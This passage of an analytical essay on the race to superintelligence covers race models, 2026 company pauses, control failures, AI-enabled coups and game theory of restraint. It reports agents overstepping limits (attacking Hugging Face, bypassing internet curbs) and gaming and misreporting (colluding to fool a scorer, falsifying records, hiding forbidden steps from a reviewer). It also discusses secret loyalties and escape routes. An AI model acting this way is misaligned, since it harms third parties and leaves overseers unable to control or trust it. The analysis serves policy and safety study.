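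But a reader commenting on the Armstrong model in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page, points out that teams have to make an AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world. For example, an army has little use for drones that ignore orders, and a bank won't let software that invents transactions manage its accounts.

The history of chatbots suggests that safety research can also make a product much better. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped to develop a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method also made the model less likely to produce false or toxic text.

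According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues (2021) use a formal model in which safety and research progress are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Under that assumption, a developer that cares only about winning the race still has some reason to invest in safety.

Competition rewards precautions against common, visible failures more than precautions against rare or delayed ones. Customers quickly notice when a model gives wrong answers or deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor, but they can't tell whether it would behave differently if it were more powerful or had more access. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would seem reliable to most buyers. Losing control of a superintelligence would be one of the rare or delayed failures.

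The trade-off between safety and speed is probably real but smaller than the models assume. As a hypothetical example, suppose complete precautions would take a developer 12 months, but eight of those months would improve the product enough to make up for the time they took. The precautions would then set the developer back by only four months, so a developer with a four-month lead could take all of them without falling behind.

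### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's main reply to concerns about safety is that a large lead gives the United States more time. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that the country could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" if necessary. For example, during the intelligence explosion it could do extra work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

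The Armstrong model supports him up to a point. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader uses its whole lead for safety. In the earlier example, the leader used its lead of 0.3 to reach a safety level of 0.3, which left its score equal to that of a follower with no precautions. So a developer that fears losing may still stop to take precautions, but only until its lead runs out.

If complete precautions take 12 months and none of that time improves the product, a leader with a six-month lead and an enmity of 1 reaches a safety level of 0.5. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead is enough for complete safety, because a follower that halved its own precautions to overtake the leader would be no better off than if it let the leader finish safely. A state that says it wants a decisive advantage makes its rival fear its success, which increases the lead it needs to be safe and so undermines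 Aschenbrenner's plan for making the race safe.

This calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every month of precautions is equally useful. If developers deal with the worst dangers first, six months might remove much more than half the risk.

The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was, which is hard to measure. In the model, a developer that knows only its own capability takes the same precautions whether its rival is close or far behind.

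Another difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't belong to any one company. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, but the leading American company may be only weeks ahead of the next one. If it stopped for seven months, its American competitors would overtake it long before China did. The United States could use its lead to slow down only if its companies did so together, by agreement or by law, or if the government merged them into one project. A single project would at least remove the pressure that American companies put on each other, which is an argument for something like the Manhattan Project, but it would look more threatening to China than several companies selling commercial products.

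Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead for both alignment and military superiority, and the two uses compete for time. If a two-year lead would be decisive and the United States spends one year of it on alignment, it has a year left to develop and build new weapons before China has a comparable system. He could reply that the armed forces would spend the first year building weapons that existing AI had already designed. That would help only if that AI could be trusted to design weapons before the alignment work was finished.

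Even if leaders have enough time for safety work, they might not use it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose, according to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The United States had another reason to hurry because it was still at war with Japan, but the end of the race with Germany did not slow the project down.

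In other models, a leader might pause if it feared a catastrophe enough. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technologies in general, finds that a follower won't use such a technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues find that a larger gap between the competitors reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If that is right, a bigger American lead could make a desperate rival more reckless, even as it gave American developers more time.

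### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

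This is close to what the Armstrong model predicts, since Anthropic made its caution depend on the size of its lead. The change isn't necessarily reckless, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none will pause in a close race.

Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

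OpenAI went further in September. After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

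These decisions count against the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, because OpenAI gave up training time and a finished product while its competitors could keep working. The pauses also suggest that carelessness can slow a developer down, since OpenAI would have lost less time if it had contained its agents properly from the start.

These cases are weaker evidence that companies will take precautions before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed incidents. The company also had commercial reasons to respond, because customers, courts and regulators could punish it for another attack. The model it shelved is a better example of precaution, since internal tests revealed the problem before the public had access. An accident with a superintelligence might not leave a company time to respond.

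Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model from November to January is different, because Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it. The delay was a precaution of at least six weeks, and it came nine months after the company dropped its firmer pledge. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over China, so the delay resembles the plan to use part of a lead for safety. But it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. It also came soon after OpenAI's pause, so Anthropic may have expected to lose less ground than usual.

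Announced pauses also give a favourable picture of the industry, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause but little to publicise a test it shortened or skipped.

### From companies to states

Competition between states could put more pressure on safety than competition between companies does. A company that falls behind loses customers and staff but can try again with its next model, while a government that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage expects no second chance. In the models, this means higher enmity, which gives states more to gain from cutting corners.

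States also have no authority above them to enforce common rules. A government can require every company in its country to run the same tests, so that no company loses by being careful. Rendall and colleagues note that this is much harder between countries. They add that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors. Rivalry with China can therefore weaken safety at American companies before the US government has any superintelligence project.

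Some differences between states and companies favour a race between states. A race between two states has fewer competitors than one between five companies, and in the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 1.5, a race between two teams is safer than one between five, regardless of what the teams know. But other actors may join the race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have competed with the leading companies, but cheaper computing power would give more of them a chance.

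A government also bears harm to its whole population, whereas a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy facing an autocratic rival takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. This result depends on their assumption about how autocracies behave, and they do not test the result on real technology races.

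Secrecy may be the most important difference. The public could put pressure on OpenAI in 2026 because the July attack hit a well-known company, which disclosed it within days. A military project could hide a similar accident from its country's citizens and from its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued the weapons programme.

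## Control of the system by the winner, and control of the winner by its citizens

A developer that cut no corners could still lose control of a superintelligent system, because nobody yet knows how to make one reliably obedient. If the system did obey, the people giving it orders might become impossible to control. Advocates of racing tend to assume that the United States would control its superintelligence and that Americans would still govern the United States.

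### How a decisive lead raises the risk

Katzke and Futerman argue that if AGI would give its holder a decisive military advantage, a loss of control would be both more likely and more severe than it would otherwise be.

The danger is severe because no army could stop such a system. People have to launch a nuclear weapon, but much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act without them. Rendall and colleagues explain that even a system that isn't hostile might harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for example by using resources they need.

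How bad it would be to lose control of the system depends on where the military advantage comes from. If the system only designed weapons, which people then took two years to build and operated themselves, it would have no army if its developers lost control of it in the first month. If it also ran the factories and the weapons, people would have nothing left to stop it with. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lack of weapons would hold a superintelligence back for long, because it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

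The claim about likelihood takes three steps:

1. To be decisive, a system has to be stronger than today's armies and also stronger than every rival AI system, or coalition of them, that exists when its developers finish it.

2. The leader can get that far ahead only if its systems improve extremely fast as they approach superintelligence.

3. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and such fast progress leaves little time to develop new methods.

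Katzke and Futerman consider an exception to the second step, in which a leader pulls ahead slowly. They think this is unlikely because rivals would have time to attack or steal, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Neither reason is conclusive, since a losing state might decide that an attack was too dangerous, and a country with most of the world's advanced chips might build up a large lead over several years, which would give it time to work on control. A state that gained a decisive advantage is therefore more likely to have made a sudden leap, but it need not have.

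Katzke and Futerman also compare two risks without measuring either. If the chance of losing control were 1% with gradual progress and 5% with a sudden leap, the leap would be five times as dangerous, but a frightened government might still accept that risk. Their argument therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the probability of losing control "is high".

People need other evidence for an absolute figure, and experts disagree about it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but Rendall and colleagues point out that this reinforces what a system does and does not determine why. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, and more power would help with almost any of them. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would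 emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Whether safety research would speed up as well

An obvious reply to the third step is that AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers can also work on safety. If capabilities research and safety research both became ten times faster, developers would do as much safety work on each generation of models as before, in a tenth of the time.

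The problem arises if AI speeds up safety research less than development. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a new generation of models and doing the safety work for it each take 12 months. AI then makes development and 70% of the safety work ten times faster. The other 30% still needs people and takes as long as before, perhaps because they have to judge results that no automatic test can check. Development now takes 1.2 months and the safety work takes 4.4, so a developer that waited for the safety work would fall more than two generations behind a rival that didn't.

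Development has its own bottlenecks, such as computing power, so the gap could be smaller than this or even favour safety. That depends on how much of the safety work AI systems can do without people, and how far people can trust the results.

An Anthropic experiment published in August 2026 gives some evidence on both points. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored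 the model, and the agents shared their results.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading results. The agents could not train a model to imitate a more capable one, and they never saw the test questions. Methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities did not count. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so uneven improvements lowered it. With just two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 64% of the gap to a perfect score on one and 25% on the other would score 40%. A method that made no progress on one of its benchmarks would score zero.

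The best methods worked on all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had not been working towards, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

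Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had only one attempt. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on tasks like these.

Automated monitors also caught the agents breaking or evading the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The agents and the reviewer that approved their code were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody knows how much cheating the reviewer missed.

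The experiment weakens the claim that rapid progress must leave safety research behind. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems that people can't easily score, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, or finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. An automated researcher could be dangerous on such problems, they note, because people might not notice its mistakes. Controlling a superintelligence involves both of these problems, so people probably still have to do the largest share of the work on the most dangerous problems.

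### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI systems escaping their developer's limits. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it and reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

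OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Several of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for other agents. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.

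About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the attack quickly took part.

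The agents broke into another company's computers to get a passing score, which fits the theory that ordinary goals can lead an AI system to seek access and resources. Together they also achieved things that probably none of them would have achieved alone, which counts against the idea that developers can rely on keeping systems apart.

In other ways the agents were unlike the schemers in the worst scenarios. When they tried to falsify records of their actions, their stated purpose was to fool the scorer, and they were wrong about what the scorer checked. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

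OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flag. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would need to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes dealt with the real cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, so a country with a lead of several months could spend much of that lead understanding a single incident.

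Developers' own risk ratings mostly measure what a model can do. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, making it the company's first model to reach that level. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, a rating like this concerns severity. How much damage a model can do doesn't determine whether it follows instructions.

### What present systems can reveal about superintelligence

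These findings show that training can produce systems that knowingly break rules, and that many copies of a system can cooperate in ways nobody planned. Advocates of racing therefore can't dismiss loss of control as pure speculation.

It is much harder to infer from these findings how likely a superintelligence would be to disobey. A more capable system might better understand what people want and resort to cheating less often, but it might also be better at hiding what it does. Evidence from agents that left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read can't settle which effect would be stronger.

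The investigators could explain the attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning and, as Wijk and colleagues noticed, showed no sign of trying to falsify it. Developers can't count on this in every future system. They also tend to fix the faults they can see, so a long run of successful tests may mean either that a system is safe or that they can't see its remaining faults. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success would make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

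Evidence from one generation of models is most useful when the next is only slightly more capable. Developers can then find out what went wrong and adjust. A sudden leap in capability is the most likely route to a decisive advantage, but it would also take developers furthest from anything they had tested. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. That may be too pessimistic, but people would still need time to act on any later warning.

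### How power abroad becomes power at home

Controlling the system would create a different danger, because whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the controllers might be one company's leaders, the head of a government project, or part of the national security establishment. According to AI Frontiers, Congress probably could not meaningfully oversee an agency with such a system, and courts probably could not enforce rulings against it.

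Courts and legislatures rely on soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out lawful orders and, occasionally, to refuse unlawful ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which relying on people restrains a government. If a government treats its security forces too badly, or harms the communities they come from, the forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual members can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints in a democracy as well as under the victorious dictator whom Aschenbrenner fears.

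South Korea depended on the second restraint in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the decree within about three hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which robots would not have done unless someone had designed them to.

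In one respect, taking over the United States would be easier than defeating China, because American citizens and courts have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A system that couldn't find China's submarines might still be enough for a coup in Washington. The domestic danger could therefore arise before the United States gained a decisive advantage over China, and even if it never gained one.

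People in the United States could obstruct an American system in ways that China could not. Federal agents can enter a data centre, a utility can cut off its electricity, and its employees can resign or talk to journalists. These options work only while the system still depends on people who might refuse to cooperate.

The research organisation Forethought has studied how a small group might get around these obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties. These systems would appear to serve the law while advancing one group's interests. An entire AI workforce could consist of copies of a few systems, so a single compromised model could spread through a government. Officials or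 foreign spies might plant such loyalties, but the three researchers consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially once those leaders have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal only to them.

A coup might not need secret loyalties. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually begin using it to gain power. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom might back out or inform on the rest, but AI systems could do most of their work. An automated army would also be a target for outsiders. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a successful cyberattack would give the attacker control of the army, whereas most attacks only destroy an enemy's weapons.

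These scenarios are hypothetical, and coups have been very rare in rich, long-established democracies. But that record comes from a time when a coup needed the help of thousands of people. Some AI developers have taken the danger seriously for years. In 2017, according to Reason (2026), OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned fellow co-founder Elon Musk against a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

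### Whether a constitution could contain the project

Aschenbrenner replies that Americans already have a system for restraining powerful people. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" and to preserve the country's "raucous plurality". A government project would answer to elected leaders, Congress and the courts, while a company's chief executive answers mainly to a board. The project's officers would also have sworn to defend the Constitution.

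Nuclear weapons offer some support for this view. Since 1945, American presidents have controlled weapons that could destroy any city, and none has used them to rule by force at home. Congress also brought the nuclear programme under civilian control in 1946 by creating the Atomic Energy Commission.

Nuclear weapons are little use for governing. A president who wanted to rule as a dictator would still need the cooperation of soldiers and officials to arrest judges, read journalists' messages and collect taxes. A superintelligence could do those jobs, which makes it a different kind of power from nuclear weapons, which the US Constitution has contained since 1945.

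Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Power* (2024), an essay on superintelligence and republican government, has influenced critics of the race. Rendall and colleagues quote its claim that a superintelligence would have powers "traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Katzke and Futerman cite the essay when they argue that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy. Republics have protected the public by limiting despotic power, but it is hard to believe that any limit would work on a power this large. If none could, they write, the best remaining hope might be an enlightened despot, the kind of ruler the framers of the Constitution were trying to make unnecessary.

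Limits on power in a republic have always depended on somebody being able to resist. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the historian Polybius, who thought Rome's constitution was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others, and not simply because Romans were virtuous. A constitution restrains leaders through the penalties they would face for abusing power, so Aschenbrenner's hope requires institutions that could still penalize the project's leaders.

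Pessimism about limiting the winner's power is most convincing if one group controls a single system that is far superior to all others. If Congress, the courts, the states and several companies had comparable systems, each might still be able to resist the rest. Americans could in principle divide control of superintelligence this way, but a race pushes them towards a single, secret project. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months but learned the full details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president. Congress took charge of the nuclear programme after the war, but it might not be able to do the same with superintelligence if the group controlling it had already used it to stage a coup.

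### Safeguards in the system and in the law

One technical safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Katzke and Futerman compare this with wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Anthropic already includes such a rule in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. Lawfare explains that developers use such documents to choose training data and to decide which behaviour to reward.

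The same company writes the rule, trains the system and can change both. The California Law Review article finds genuine philosophical thought in Anthropic's document but little historical reason to expect corporate ethics to survive commercial pressure. A leader who wanted a loyal system could also keep the published rule and secretly train a different model. In a crisis such as a disputed election, each side would claim to be legitimate, and the system would have to choose between them.

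This safeguard also conflicts with the first kind of control. A system that can refuse its operators' orders is partly outside their control, and its judgement may be wrong. Developers could reduce the conflict by letting the system refuse to help but not resist correction or shutdown. But a would-be dictator could then retrain it until it obeyed. The safeguard therefore protects the public only if institutions also prevent the leader from retraining the system alone.

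One such safeguard is to require several people to agree before anyone takes a dangerous action. Two officers must act together to fire an American land-based missile, and an AI project could require approval from separate offices before anyone retrained its most capable model or gave it unusual powers. Amodei proposed, for safety reasons, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators could also look for secret loyalties, but they might miss a well-hidden one that appeared only in a situation that no test reproduced.

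*Liberty by Design* argues that new laws would be necessary but not sufficient, because an executive branch with superintelligence would be too strong for today's oversight and enforcement. It proposes using AI for oversight. For example, a congressional committee could have AI systems read every order the project's leaders gave. The committee's systems would need to be nearly as capable as the ones they were checking, and they would have to come from outside the project, or they might share its hidden loyalties.

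That is an argument for having several developers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) contends that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, and that pluralism is the one thing an authoritarian rival can't copy without losing control. The article accepts that some capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, should not go to unverified strangers. Several well-guarded developers would be safer in that respect than open release, although each would give spies another target.

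Here, improving one kind of control can weaken the other. A single national project would ease the competition between American companies, but it would also remove the rivals that could expose or resist a project leader who tried to seize power. Keeping several companies would preserve both the rivals and the competition. A government with plenty of time could look for an arrangement that served both purposes, such as separate companies under common safety rules, but a government in a hurry would be more likely to accept one danger or the other.

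### An American autocracy and a Chinese one

Advocates can accept most of this and still prefer an American victory, because a chance of keeping freedom is better than none. An authoritarian government would certainly control the system if China won, whereas the United States might remain a democracy after winning. China already censors the press and has no independent courts, while an American usurper would have to overcome institutions that have resisted abuses before.

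This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the winner's identity doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the United States should race. Racing can change both the country's chance of winning and its chance of remaining a democracy afterwards. Suppose, leaving aside war and loss of control, that the United States has a 50% chance of being first if it develops AI openly and cautiously, and a 75% chance of remaining a democracy if it wins. The chance of a democratic winner is then 37.5%. Suppose a secret crash programme raises the chance of being first to 70%. The chance of a democratic winner falls to 35% if the programme cuts the chance of remaining a democracy to 50%, but rises to 42% if it cuts that chance only to 60%. These figures are invented to illustrate that racing can reduce the chance of a democratic winner even when it makes a Chinese victory less likely.

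Even a democratic winner would answer only to its own citizens. More than 95% of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would live under a power they could neither remove nor resist. Many might still prefer it to China, but the racers' promise to defend self-government would hold only for Americans.

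The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the army, and a general or company head with a superintelligence could overthrow the party as easily as their American counterparts could overthrow Congress. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to be wary of the technology even if they expect to win. They could respond by holding back, or by giving control of the project to a few trusted people, which would make a Chinese victory even more dangerous for everyone else.

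## Racing or mutual restraint as a choice between two states

Leaders who take all these dangers seriously may still race if they expect their rival to. Some would race even if they were certain that the rival was holding back, because they want to win. Others would race only if they doubted that the rival was holding back. Reassurance can prevent a race only if both governments would rather hold back together than win alone.

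Game theorists describe the two situations by how each state ranks four outcomes:

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Racing alone | Mutual restraint |
| Second | Mutual restraint | Racing alone |
| Third | Mutual race | Mutual race |
| Worst | Restraint alone | Restraint alone |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a mutual race is the only Nash equilibrium. A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. In either one, a state gains nothing by changing course alone.

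Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The paper's payoff table must be read with the column player's payoff first in each cell, although game theorists normally put the row player's first. Under the usual order, a state would get 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Restraint would then be better whether the rival held back (10 against 0) or raced (2 against 1), so trust wouldn't matter, which contradicts the paper's description of the game.

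### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, restraint is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so it can be the better choice even for a state that thinks its rival will probably race.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9, restraint is better only if *p* is above 50%. If it is 12, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than 10*p*, the value of restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the state does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back.

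In general, let *g* be how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and *h* how much better a mutual race is than holding back alone. A state in a trust dilemma should hold back if *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). Katzke and Futerman write that the required probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but that isn't always true. If mutual restraint were worth 20 and racing alone 12, the gap would be much wider than in their table, but the required probability would still be 1/9.

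Their case therefore depends on racing being dangerous even for a state that races alone, but some of the dangers they describe are greatest when both states race. A state with no competitor has less reason to rush, so it could spend longer on safety and allow more public oversight. That makes racing alone more attractive than a mutual race and could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. However, the rival might still attack, the system might be uncontrollable, and the people in charge of it might seize power.

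In their example, a government accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of a Chinese superintelligence. That government would hold back if it thought the Chinese risk was below 10%, so to reassure it, an agreement would need to cut that risk by just over half, not eliminate it.

The physicist Arthur Compton took a stricter view of such risks. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require governments to be this selfless, but it leaves out any benefit of winning beyond avoiding defeat. A government that also wanted the wealth or power that superintelligence might bring would need the Chinese risk to be lower still before choosing restraint.

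### How likely a disaster has to be

A 2026 online post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each state gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, unless the winner loses control of the system, a disaster that gives both −*r*. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*) − *qr* on average. This is less than the 0 from mutual restraint when *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), so a state then does worse by racing alone than by joining in restraint.

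If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control has to be above 50% for the game to be a trust dilemma. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to come second, because a state that knows its rival is holding back doesn't have to worry about coming second.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence can't be a model for AI. A government can build nuclear weapons and never use them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it is as dangerous as using it. A state that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The calculation above shows that a state can have good reason to hold back even when the risk is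 much lower, if it trusts its rival. But Ash is right that misplaced trust would do great harm.

Close to the threshold, a state would need almost complete trust. The table applies the rule for *p* to the post's model, assuming that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of losing control | How sure a state must be that its rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
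| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

A treaty that is possible in principle at a 10% risk would therefore collapse at the first doubt, while one at a 30% risk could survive much more suspicion. A commenter on the post objects that winning could be as good as disaster would be bad, since the winner might shape the future according to its own values, but sets this aside because real decision-makers seldom calculate that way. Two governments with the same estimate of risk could still reach different answers if they value the outcomes differently, and neither can easily observe how the other values them.

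### Four outcomes in a model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues add a leader, a follower and some uncertainty about who will win. In their model, a racing state has a safety level of 0.85, reflecting the 15% risk of disaster, and a pausing state has a level of 1. Only the winner's level affects the risk of disaster. The loss from a disaster is *C* times the value of a safe win.

A state's best choice depends on five other quantities:

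- *L*, its chance of losing if both states pause
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- *s*, the safety level of a state that races
- *σ*, the uncertainty about the technology
- *B*, the boost from racing against a pausing rival, which equals (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*

If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well when:

*C* > (*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

If its rival is racing, it still prefers to pause when:

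*C* > (*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1

If the two states are equal, so that *L* is 0.5, and the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do.

The thresholds are so far apart because restraint reduces the risk of disaster much less when the rival is racing. If both states are pausing and one starts to race, its chance of a safe win rises from 50% to about 69.5% and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 12.3%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points in its chance of a safe win for each point of added risk. If both are racing and one pauses, the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival is still racing and will probably win. The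 pausing state's own chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%, a loss of 8.9 points for each point of risk removed.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", only a mutual race is stable. In "Trust", a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table gives the values of *C* that produce each outcome, calculated from their formulas with the same winner's advantage, safety and uncertainty as before.

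| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

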